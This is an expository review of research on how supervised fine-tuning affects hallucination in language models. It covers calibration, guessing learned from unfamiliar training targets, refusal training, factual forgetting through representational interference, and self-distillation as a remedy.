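If the earlier probabilities of 0.40 for Leeds, 0.35 for Kelderby and 0.25 for London are perfectly calibrated over many people about whom the model is equally unsure, the model writes its top guess in 40% of the biographies and is right in 40% of those. The same reasoning applies to its second and third guesses. It therefore names the right town in 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the biographies and a wrong one in 65.5%, and all of them sound equally certain. Gao calls this miscalibration, but the token probabilities are calibrated and only the wording is overconfident.

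A model that perfectly imitates its training examples also admits ignorance only as often as their writers did. If no training biography says that a birthplace is unknown, the model gives such a sentence a probability near zero, however unsure it is about where the person was born.

Softer labels don't stop the model from guessing. A soft label that gave three towns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, matching the model's own, would leave those probabilities unchanged, and every sampled biography would still name a town. Label smoothing hardly helps either, because with *β* = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token that could begin an admission of ignorance gets a target probability of one in a million. A teacher's soft labels would help only if the teacher often declined to answer at that point.

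Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to withhold what it knows. Goldberg notes that a model trained on another model's answers may pick up both faults, guessing when only the other model knew the answer and declining to answer when only it knows the answer itself.

Gao's reasoning applies to pretraining too, since people who write web pages also know things that the model doesn't, and Gao's examples of the problem are GPT-2 and GPT-3. The argument therefore explains why SFT on confident answers doesn't stop a base model from guessing. SFT would have to change something else to make hallucinations more frequent. For instance, it might make the model answer more questions, give more detail, or rely less on what it knows.

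### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on unknown facts affects its use of facts it already knows. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short factual questions about people, places and works, with answers from the Wikidata database.

They first measured how reliably the base model answered each question. They put the question to the model under ten different prompts, each of which contained four randomly chosen examples from the same type of question. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the system always takes the most likely token, and 16 sampled answers. That makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories, in a scheme that they call SLiCK:

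| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
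| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

This is a strict definition of "unknown", because a single right answer in 170 attempts makes a fact at least weakly known. Test results also support it. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built equal-sized training sets with different shares of Unknown questions. They either stopped training when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, or continued for 50 epochs, by which point the model had learned every training answer. No test question appeared in the training data, so the model had to rely on its existing knowledge. The researchers took lower test accuracy as a sign of more hallucination.

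The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones. At the early stopping point, it gave the right answer to most of the Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown questions from the training set hardly changed test accuracy at that stage. After 50 epochs, however, models trained on the full sets did worse than models trained only on the Known part, and the gap widened as the share of Unknown questions grew. Long training on Known questions alone reduced accuracy only a little, so the number of epochs can't explain the decline by itself.

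A linear regression summarizes the pattern. If the training set *D* holds |*D*| questions, and the model has so far learned *N*<sub>known</sub> of the Known and *N*<sub>unknown</sub> of the Unknown ones, then test accuracy in percent is roughly

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

The fit explains 86% of the variance. For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, it implies that learning all the Unknown answers lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. With such a training set, measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

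The results show that SFT can add missing facts, but only slowly and while making other answers worse, which answers the objection that it would simply fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. The results also limit how much the argument can explain, because SFT often makes only a few passes through its data, and in this experiment Unknown questions did little harm until the model had trained for longer than that. The epoch at which harm begins probably depends on the learning rate and the model, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

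They also trained separate models on a single category each, with the natural mixture for comparison. These are the accuracies at early stopping and after 50 epochs:

| Training questions | All test questions, early | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, early | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
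| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The best training questions were the MaybeKnown ones, which the model could answer only some of the time. Models trained on them did as well on HighlyKnown questions as models trained only on HighlyKnown questions, and better on MaybeKnown questions (69.9% against 60.1%). Training only on what the model knows perfectly would therefore throw away useful examples.

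The harm also spread to types of question that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues held out seven relations, so a model might be trained on where places are and tested on who founded something. In the regression for these questions, learning Unknown answers again lowered accuracy (coefficient −3.0), and learning Known answers raised it (+3.2). Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of producing answers without grounding them in what it knows.

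### Guesses that copy the training answers

If a model learns to guess, its guesses should resemble the answers it trained on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a precise prediction. They reason that a base model has few useful associations for an unfamiliar question, which makes the right answer hard to learn. The model can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with unfamiliar questions. The best it can do without using the question at all is

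$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where *s*ᵢ is the training target for question *i* and 𝓛 is the loss. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". With cross-entropy loss, it gives each answer a probability equal to its share among the unfamiliar targets, just as in the "physics" example. They predict that the model falls back on this distribution when it meets an unfamiliar question in use.

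To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU. They scored each question's unfamiliarity by how little probability the base model gave to the right answer. In one training set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the targets for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

Both fine-tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread targets moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, while the other moved toward 50% B and 50% C. Their training differed only in the targets for unfamiliar questions, so those targets must have caused the difference.

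Both training sets used hard labels, but neither model put all its probability on one letter for the least familiar questions. Their probabilities approached the mix of letters in the training data, as expected from the proper scoring argument.

The account is clearest for questions entirely outside the model's knowledge. Many real questions are only partly outside it, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. A model with no information about Ilse Marrow may still infer from the name or the prompt that a British town is more likely than a Japanese one, so its guess won't be completely random.

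### Putting refusals on the right questions

If unfamiliar targets determine how a model guesses, changing them to "I don't know" should make it refuse instead. Schulman and Goldberg doubted that supervised training alone could achieve this. The people who write the answers don't know what knowledge the model has, so they can show it how to express uncertainty but not when. Goldberg's example was a model trained never to answer questions about people, which would refuse even when it had the knowledge to answer. Both therefore recommended reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates its own answers and receives a score for each.

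Kang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by testing the base model first. They took questions from TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, sampled 12 answers to each and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three models:

- A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- A model trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and on true answers for the rest, mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
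- A control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets, but placed at random, refused about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

The control shows that refusals must be paired with the questions this particular model can't answer, not just added to the data. It also shows that supervised training with ordinary hard labels can teach a model when to refuse, provided that someone has measured what the model knows.

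Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test on their half-Known, half-Unknown training set by replacing every Unknown answer with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer was 61.8% at both stopping points. Since the model refused many questions, it is more informative to convert the results into shares of all test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown questions | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Refused |
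|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True answers | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the refusals removed about 35 percentage points of wrong answers and about 7 points of right ones. Long training still reduced the number of right answers slightly, but only because the model refused more often; the answers it did give were no less accurate.

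In RL experiments by Kang and colleagues, whether a model learned to guess depended on how refusals were scored. Each model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When a refusal also lost 3 points, a guess could never score worse than a refusal, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, because 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is positive only for *p* > 0.6, and the model learned to refuse. Ordinary SFT on answers without refusals resembles the scheme that rewards guessing, since it never presents a refusal as the better choice.

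### From short answers to biographies

Most of this evidence comes from answers only a few words long. For a biography, refusing the whole request is often too crude, because the model may know the subject's profession but not her birthplace. The ideal target would include the profession and leave out the birthplace, but writing such targets for every subject is expensive.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with ordinary SFT to write biographies and to summarize the plots of books and films from memory. As the subjects became less familiar, the answers contained fewer true claims and more false ones. In their sample answers, the amount of detail stayed about the same. For *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model invented a plot about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. On average, FActScore's checker found support for 47% of the claims in the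 biographies and 45% of those in the plot summaries.

One would expect this from a model that copies the form of its training answers. But any model makes more mistakes about subjects it knows less well, and Kang and colleagues didn't train an SFT model on biographies without the unfamiliar details for comparison. They did continue training with RL, using a reward model that predicted FActScore's verdicts and applied the same scores of +2 and −3 to each fact. When they trained this reward model on samples from Llama 2 7B itself, the supported share rose to 64% for biographies and 80% for plots. The resulting model wrote at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so many of the SFT model's false claims could have been avoided without giving up true ones.

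The source of the reward model's training data made a large difference. When it was trained on samples from GPT-3.5 instead, the supported shares were only 53% and 54%. GPT-3.5 has learned facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't, so some unfamiliar statements in those samples earned high scores. The reward model then overrated unfamiliar statements in general, the same fault Kang and colleagues found in models that write answers.

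In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with passages from a search system in the prompt. The biographies written with search results were much more accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and had both copies write biographies of 183 other people without search results.

| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
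|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with search results | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with search results | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The model fine-tuned on more accurate targets was less accurate than the other fine-tuned model, although better data would normally give a better model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the search results contained facts the base model hadn't learned, so training on them made it more likely to write about things it hadn't learned. However, the two fine-tuned models differ by only 2.2 points, and Lin and colleagues didn't check which facts the base model had learned.

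The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO). When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer biographies written with search results over its own, its FActScore dropped to 23.5, with 34.9 wrong facts per biography. This supports their diagnosis, but unlike SFT, DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected answers.

They saw a similar decline with the larger Llama 2 70B and a general dataset of instructions with human answers. Given five example biographies in the prompt, the base model scored 53.1. The score fell to 44.7 after SFT on the human answers and to 48.5 after SFT on answers the base model had written. Much of the change came from longer answers. The model trained on human answers wrote 5.8 more correct facts and 13.3 more wrong ones per biography than the base model, so about 30% of the net increase was correct.

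SFT can also raise the number of errors by making answers longer. A model that knows only a few central facts about a person will run out of them if it learns to write as much as a well-informed human. This would happen even if the model knew every fact in the training answers, so the 70B comparison can't separate the effect of training on unknown facts from the effect of writing more. The 7B experiment separates them better because its two fine-tuned models wrote similar amounts, 35.2 and 37.2 facts per biography.

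### What the argument predicts

The argument makes three main predictions about models fine-tuned on targets beyond their knowledge.

Models fine-tuned on targets beyond their knowledge should make more errors on unfamiliar subjects. The evidence fits this prediction, but it is a weak test because ignorance alone would also cause more errors there. A prediction about the form of the errors is more distinctive. In the MMLU experiment, the wrong answers changed with the unfamiliar targets, which neither ignorance nor hard labels alone would explain.

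**Models trained on targets beyond their knowledge should refuse less often.** In later work, Becker and colleagues lowered the share of known claims in the training answers from 100% to 50% and then to 0%. Refusals on 500 biography prompts fell from 214 to 13 and then to 4, although the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same.

**Models should improve when their unfamiliar training examples are paired with refusals.** Both tests with "I don't know" support this for short answers. The control with randomly placed refusals rules out the simplest alternative, that refusals help regardless of which examples they are paired with. In long answers, the equivalent is to omit the unfamiliar details.

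After 50 epochs of training on Unknown questions alone, PaLM 2-S answered only 55.8% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, although the base model's greedy answers to them had been right every time. A model that guesses only when it lacks an answer should still have got these right. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to answer without using its knowledge even where it had some. But training may also have damaged the stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the decline in newer models and found that its size depends on how closely the new names resemble real ones, which an explanation based only on changed behavior doesn't predict.

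## The case that learning new facts damages old ones

A model stores all its facts in the same weights. When SFT changes those weights to make "Kelderby" more likely after Ilse Marrow's name, it may also change the model's answers about other people and towns. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. It would explain why a model that used to answer a question correctly gets it wrong after training on something else. Neither overconfidence nor a habit of guessing explains such errors well.

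Kaplan and colleagues make the most detailed case that learning new facts during SFT makes a model lose facts it already knew. They call this loss factual forgetting and count only the wrong answers it causes as hallucinations.

### Separating the task from the facts

Fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches a model the form of the task, such as replying with a short name, and it also teaches the facts in the answers. To separate the two effects, Kaplan and colleagues took short questions about four kinds of fact: the country a place is in, the capital of a state, the language of a work and the country a work comes from. The questions that the base model always or never got right, under 20 prompts, gave them three sets:

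| Set | Base model's answers | Used in training? | What accuracy on it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Always right | Yes (8,000 questions) | Learning the task |
| Unknown | Never right | Yes (8,000 questions) | Learning new facts |
| Held-out known | Always right | No | Keeping old facts |

In the first one or two epochs, their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%. The decline leveled off once the model had learned nearly all the unknown facts it was going to learn. When the researchers left the unknown questions out of training, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so practice at answering questions did not cause the loss.

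Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B went through the same two stages. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% after training on known facts alone.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model recalled less reliably. The 1.5B model's accuracy dropped from about 64% to 43% on questions it had answered correctly under some prompts but not others. Leaving out the unknown facts prevented most of that loss, but accuracy on facts the base model could barely produce still fell from around 15% to about 5%. Training on the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easily recalled facts may make a model worse at recalling difficult ones.

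### City-like names and random identifiers

The two-stage curve shows that new facts cause the loss but not how. The model might run out of capacity and overwrite old facts. It might learn to answer without using its stored facts, which is the behavior-cloning explanation. Or storing a new fact might disturb old facts about similar things, which is called interference.

To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places, assigned each one to a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts. In one version, the names recombined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, each name was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions used the same question wording, countries and training procedure, and the model learned every new fact in each.

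With a million city-like names, accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. Limited capacity therefore does not explain the larger drop, since the model could learn a million facts about identifiers with little loss of accuracy. The result is also evidence against the explanation that the model learned a general habit of guessing, because both versions trained it to answer questions whose answers it could not have known.

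A narrower form of the guessing argument still holds. Random identifiers look nothing like real place names, so the model could learn to guess only when one appears. City-like names don't provide that cue, so a model that learns to guess about Bergadena could easily start guessing about Milan too.

The researchers then made names of intermediate kinds, by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They also measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. A representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes for a piece of text, and its cosine similarity to another vector is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each version had 10,000 new facts:

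| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so they could have been used to predict which names would do the most harm. The type of answer made almost no difference. With a million facts, the drop was 38 to 41 points for city-like names and about 4 points for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

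The model's internal representations provide more direct evidence of interference. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of held-out place names drifted during training, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. In the first epoch, drift reached about 5% with both kinds of name, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with city-like names. None of the held-out places appeared in the training data, so learning about places like Bergadena had changed how the model represented places like Milan.

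### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory, called an associative memory. Each subject *x* has a vector *k*<sub>*x*</sub>, its key, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*<sub>*y*</sub>. The memory is a matrix *W* that adds up one product for every stored fact:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x,$$

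where *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for subject *x*, and *s*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) is the score of answer *y* when someone asks about *x*. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles, asking about Milan would retrieve only the fact about Milan. Real keys overlap, so every fact leaks a little into the others.

Now suppose that SFT teaches the model a new fact, with subject *n* and answer *a*. The gradient for each answer's score is again *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*). With a hard label, one training step therefore changes the memory by

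$$\Delta W = \eta\Big(u_a - \sum_{y} p(y)\,u_y\Big)k_n^{\top},$$

where *η* is the learning rate. The step has the same form as a stored fact. It adds the right answer under the new subject's key and subtracts the answers that the model had expected.

To find the effect on an old fact about subject *o*, we multiply this change by the old subject's key:

$$\Delta s_y(o) = \eta\; u_y^{\top}\Big(u_a - \sum_{y'} p(y')\,u_{y'}\Big)\,\big(k_n^{\top}k_o\big).$$

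The old subject appears only in the last factor, the overlap between the two keys. The update leaves the old fact unchanged if the overlap is zero, but affects the old subject in nearly the same way as the new one if the overlap is large.

In an invented example, the model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece, and it currently gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.4 and Greece 0.1. All the vectors have length 1, the answer vectors are at right angles to each other, and *η* is 1. For Bergadena, the step raises the score of Greece by 0.9 and lowers that of Italy by 0.5. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.63 and its score for Italy falls by 0.35, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.98. The model now places Milan in Greece if the lead was 0.8, but not if it was 3. With an overlap of 0.1, the lead would have shrunk by only 0.14.

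The lead of the right answer over its closest rival is called the margin, *m*. A single new fact rarely overturns a large margin, but thousands of them may. Their pushes partly cancel, because some invented places are in Greece and others in Italy. What remains grows like a random walk, with a typical size proportional to *η*√(*S*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions and *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. This gives

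$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting should become more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin. The effect of the margin would explain why the less firmly known facts suffered more.

The derivation simplifies a lot. It holds the keys fixed, although the drift measurements show that they move, and it assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the invented places shared a limited set of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it would be poor at predicting how much. If we take the similarities of 0.45 and 0.71 as the overlaps, a million random identifiers give about the same *S* as 400,000 city-like names. The identifiers should then have caused a larger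 drop than the 10 points lost with just 10,000 city-like names, but the drop was at most 4 points.

In the formula for the training step, a soft label replaces the target's vector *u*<sub>*a*</sub> with an average of answer vectors, weighted by the label. If that label matched the model's own predictions, the step would leave the weights unchanged, so it would disturb no old facts but teach no new ones. A hard label changes the weights little when the model already gives the right answer a probability near 1, and a lot when the answer is unknown. On this account, the damage comes from combining hard labels with unknown targets.

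### Holding the model to its earlier predictions

Self-distillation uses this idea to protect old facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known questions, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture of known and unknown questions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_t/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau)\Big),$$

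where *z*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the model's scores at position *t*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The temperature *τ* makes both distributions sharper when it is below 1. They used *λ* = 1 and *τ* = 0.5.

Held-out accuracy now ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. The table compares this with other ways of limiting forgetting, each at its best setting:

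| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights toward zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects the weights that matter most for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
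| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | 95.8% | – |

Restricting the weights helped much less than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues use the memory model to explain that limiting the size of a weight change doesn't control which old facts it affects, whereas self-distillation's penalty on the output probabilities acts on the answer scores, where interference causes harm. The penalty is not computed on the held-out questions, but it seems to protect them because they share representations with the training questions. In the test with city-like names, it kept the drift of held-out representations near 5%.

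Unlike the larger teachers that Nguyen and colleagues used, this teacher has no extra knowledge to pass on. The experiment still doesn't test replacing hard labels, because the ordinary hard-label term stays in the loss throughout and teaches the new facts. Suppose the teacher puts all its probability on a wrong country, and the model being trained divides its probability between that country and the right one. With the settings above, the two terms balance when the right country has a probability of about 0.63. The model then gives the right answer if it picks the most likely token, but with far less confidence than hard labels alone would produce. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, so it remains open whether self-distillation also reduces overconfidence in practice.

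The soft label's protection comes from the teacher's relative preferences among plausible answers. In the setting with 10,000 city-like names, the loss on held-out facts fell from about 10 points to 3 when the penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which held over 90% of its probability. This was as good as using the full distribution. With 76 random tokens, the loss stayed at about 10 points. Label smoothing lacks this information about preferences because it treats all wrong answers alike.

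Freezing part of the model protects old facts differently, by stopping the model from learning new ones. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and, according to earlier research, hold much of a model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and got 94.6% of the known training questions right, but learned just 1% of the unknown facts. Training only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as standard SFT.

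This suits developers who want to teach a format or style and don't need the model to learn the facts in the training data. It was less reliable in the 7B and 8B models, which still learned enough new facts to cause forgetting when all their attention weights were trained, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix. Learning new facts also doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. When only the attention layers' query matrices were trained, the 1.5B model learned just 0.6% of the unknown facts, but its held-out accuracy was 90.1%, below the 95.8% it reached with known facts only.

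### Ordinary instruction data

Few fine-tuning datasets consist of short factual questions, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. They used another model to find examples with factual content, turned those facts into short questions and tested Qwen on 229 held-out questions whose answers it had reliably known. They measured the quality of its general answers with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares them with reference answers.

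| | Held-out facts, start | Held-out facts, end | Drop from highest value in any run | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 82.1% | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The drops are in the same direction as in the controlled experiments, but their size could mislead because all three are measured from 86.9%, the accuracy standard SFT reached after three epochs. Neither alternative ever reached that accuracy. After two more epochs, standard SFT answered 17 fewer of the 229 questions correctly, which left it only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the base model. Stopping earlier might have avoided the damage without any change to the loss. The AlpacaEval scores of standard SFT and self-distillation are too close to show which is better, because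 they rest on 200 instructions and the same base model scored from 37.8% to 39.8% in repeated tests.

Alpaca's answers can be long, but every factual test in these experiments asks for a short one, so none measures how many more false claims a biography would contain. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) comes closer by comparing models fine-tuned on known facts with models fine-tuned on unknown ones, using both short questions and biographies scored with FActScore. On average, the models trained on unknown facts fell further behind as training went on, but the gap was smaller for models that had already been instruction-tuned.

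### When the model overlooks the name

A model can also give a wrong answer while the right one is still stored in its weights. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how SFT could cause this even when every training answer is true and appeared in pretraining.

The answer to the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" is "actor". A model can answer from what it has stored about Wallock, or it can give a common occupation based on the word "occupation". If it has stored little about Wallock, the word "occupation" predicts the answer better, and training shifts the model's attention from the name to the rest of the question. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a single-layer transformer that this shift affects all questions of the same type. Training on a well-known person instead strengthens attention to names.

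In their proof, a fact's salience *S* measures how strongly the subject's name alone points to the right answer. The model gets a fact wrong once its attention to the name falls to *c*/*S* or below, where *c* is a constant. So the lower a fact's salience, the less attention the model can lose before it gets the fact wrong, even though the stored association hasn't changed.

To test this in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations. Every answer in both sets was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but one set asked about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. They tested the models on questions with other answers, so that repeating the training answers could not help. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended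 less to the subjects' names, as predicted.

The gap was widest on test questions about less popular subjects, so training on famous people worked best even for questions about obscure ones. In further experiments on larger question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the best-known half. A moderate number of well-known facts apparently offsets much of the harm.

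Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same loss of attention with facts that were entirely new. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They taught a Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about half of those people. In four variants, they replaced all the questions of one type, such as those about birth years, with questions about people the model had never seen.

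Average accuracy on the affected type fell from 54% to 25% for people whose facts the model had learned but who did not appear in fine-tuning. It fell by only about 1.5 points on the other three types, and from 19.9% to 16.4% on a set of real-world questions. Three epochs is a normal length for SFT, so new facts can do harm without the very long training that Gekhman and colleagues needed to see it.

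When Dang and colleagues kept known facts in the training data alongside unknown facts of the same type, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts of that type, accuracy dropped sharply even with a few unknown ones. Part of this drop may reflect a lack of practice, because the model no longer saw any training questions of that type that it could answer from memory.

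Attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy. To test whether one caused the other, the researchers added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. Accuracy then fell much less on the affected type and on real-world questions, which suggests that the change in attention partly caused the drop.

They also studied how the damage spreads, using questions that require a step of reasoning, such as whether someone's birth year is odd. After training on unknown people, they tested the model on reworded questions about known ones:

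| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

Asking whether the year is even changes the meaning of the question but hardly any of its words, and it left most of the damage in place. A paraphrase with the same meaning avoided most of it. This fits the results with city-like names, where the harm was also linked to similarity in form. A test that uses the same wording as the training questions may therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten.

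### Lost or merely not recalled

If SFT only makes facts harder to reach, it should be possible to recover them without reteaching them. Dang and colleagues partly did this. They trained a model on unknown facts of all types, then finished with a short stage on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. This model did better than one trained on the same examples in random order, and nearly as well as one trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even on types of fact the final stage did not cover, so the model was not simply relearning them.

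Some apparent forgetting is a problem with an answer's format or length rather than its facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions whose answers included explanations. Its score on TriviaQA, which asks for short answers to trivia questions, dropped from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on multiple-choice exams held steady. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward, and in 77.3% of them the fault was the format or length of the answer, such as an unneeded explanation after the right name. When they added four example questions to the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

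This is less of a problem for Kaplan and colleagues' results, because their held-out questions had the same format as the training questions. Their models still answered nearly all the known training questions correctly, so the models could still answer in that format.

Chen and colleagues also compared hard and soft labels directly. Alongside the medical questions, they trained the model on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, either with ordinary hard labels or with the base model's own probabilities as soft labels:

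| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | PopQA (facts of varying popularity) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Medical SFT | 44.0% | 11.6% |
| Medical SFT and Wikipedia, hard labels | 32.9% | 3.4% |
| Medical SFT and Wikipedia, soft labels | 51.6% | 15.2% |

Training on the same extra text lowered the scores with hard labels and raised them with soft labels. However, the tests accept only exact matches, and training the model to continue Wikipedia articles may have made its answers longer. The table therefore shows that soft labels preserved the base model's way of answering, but it doesn't show how many facts hard labels destroyed.

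Recall can even return during the training that suppressed it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. The first group's facts used half of the possible answers, such as towns and employers, and the second group's facts used the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. The first group never reappeared in training, so the model must have still stored the recovered facts when recall collapsed.

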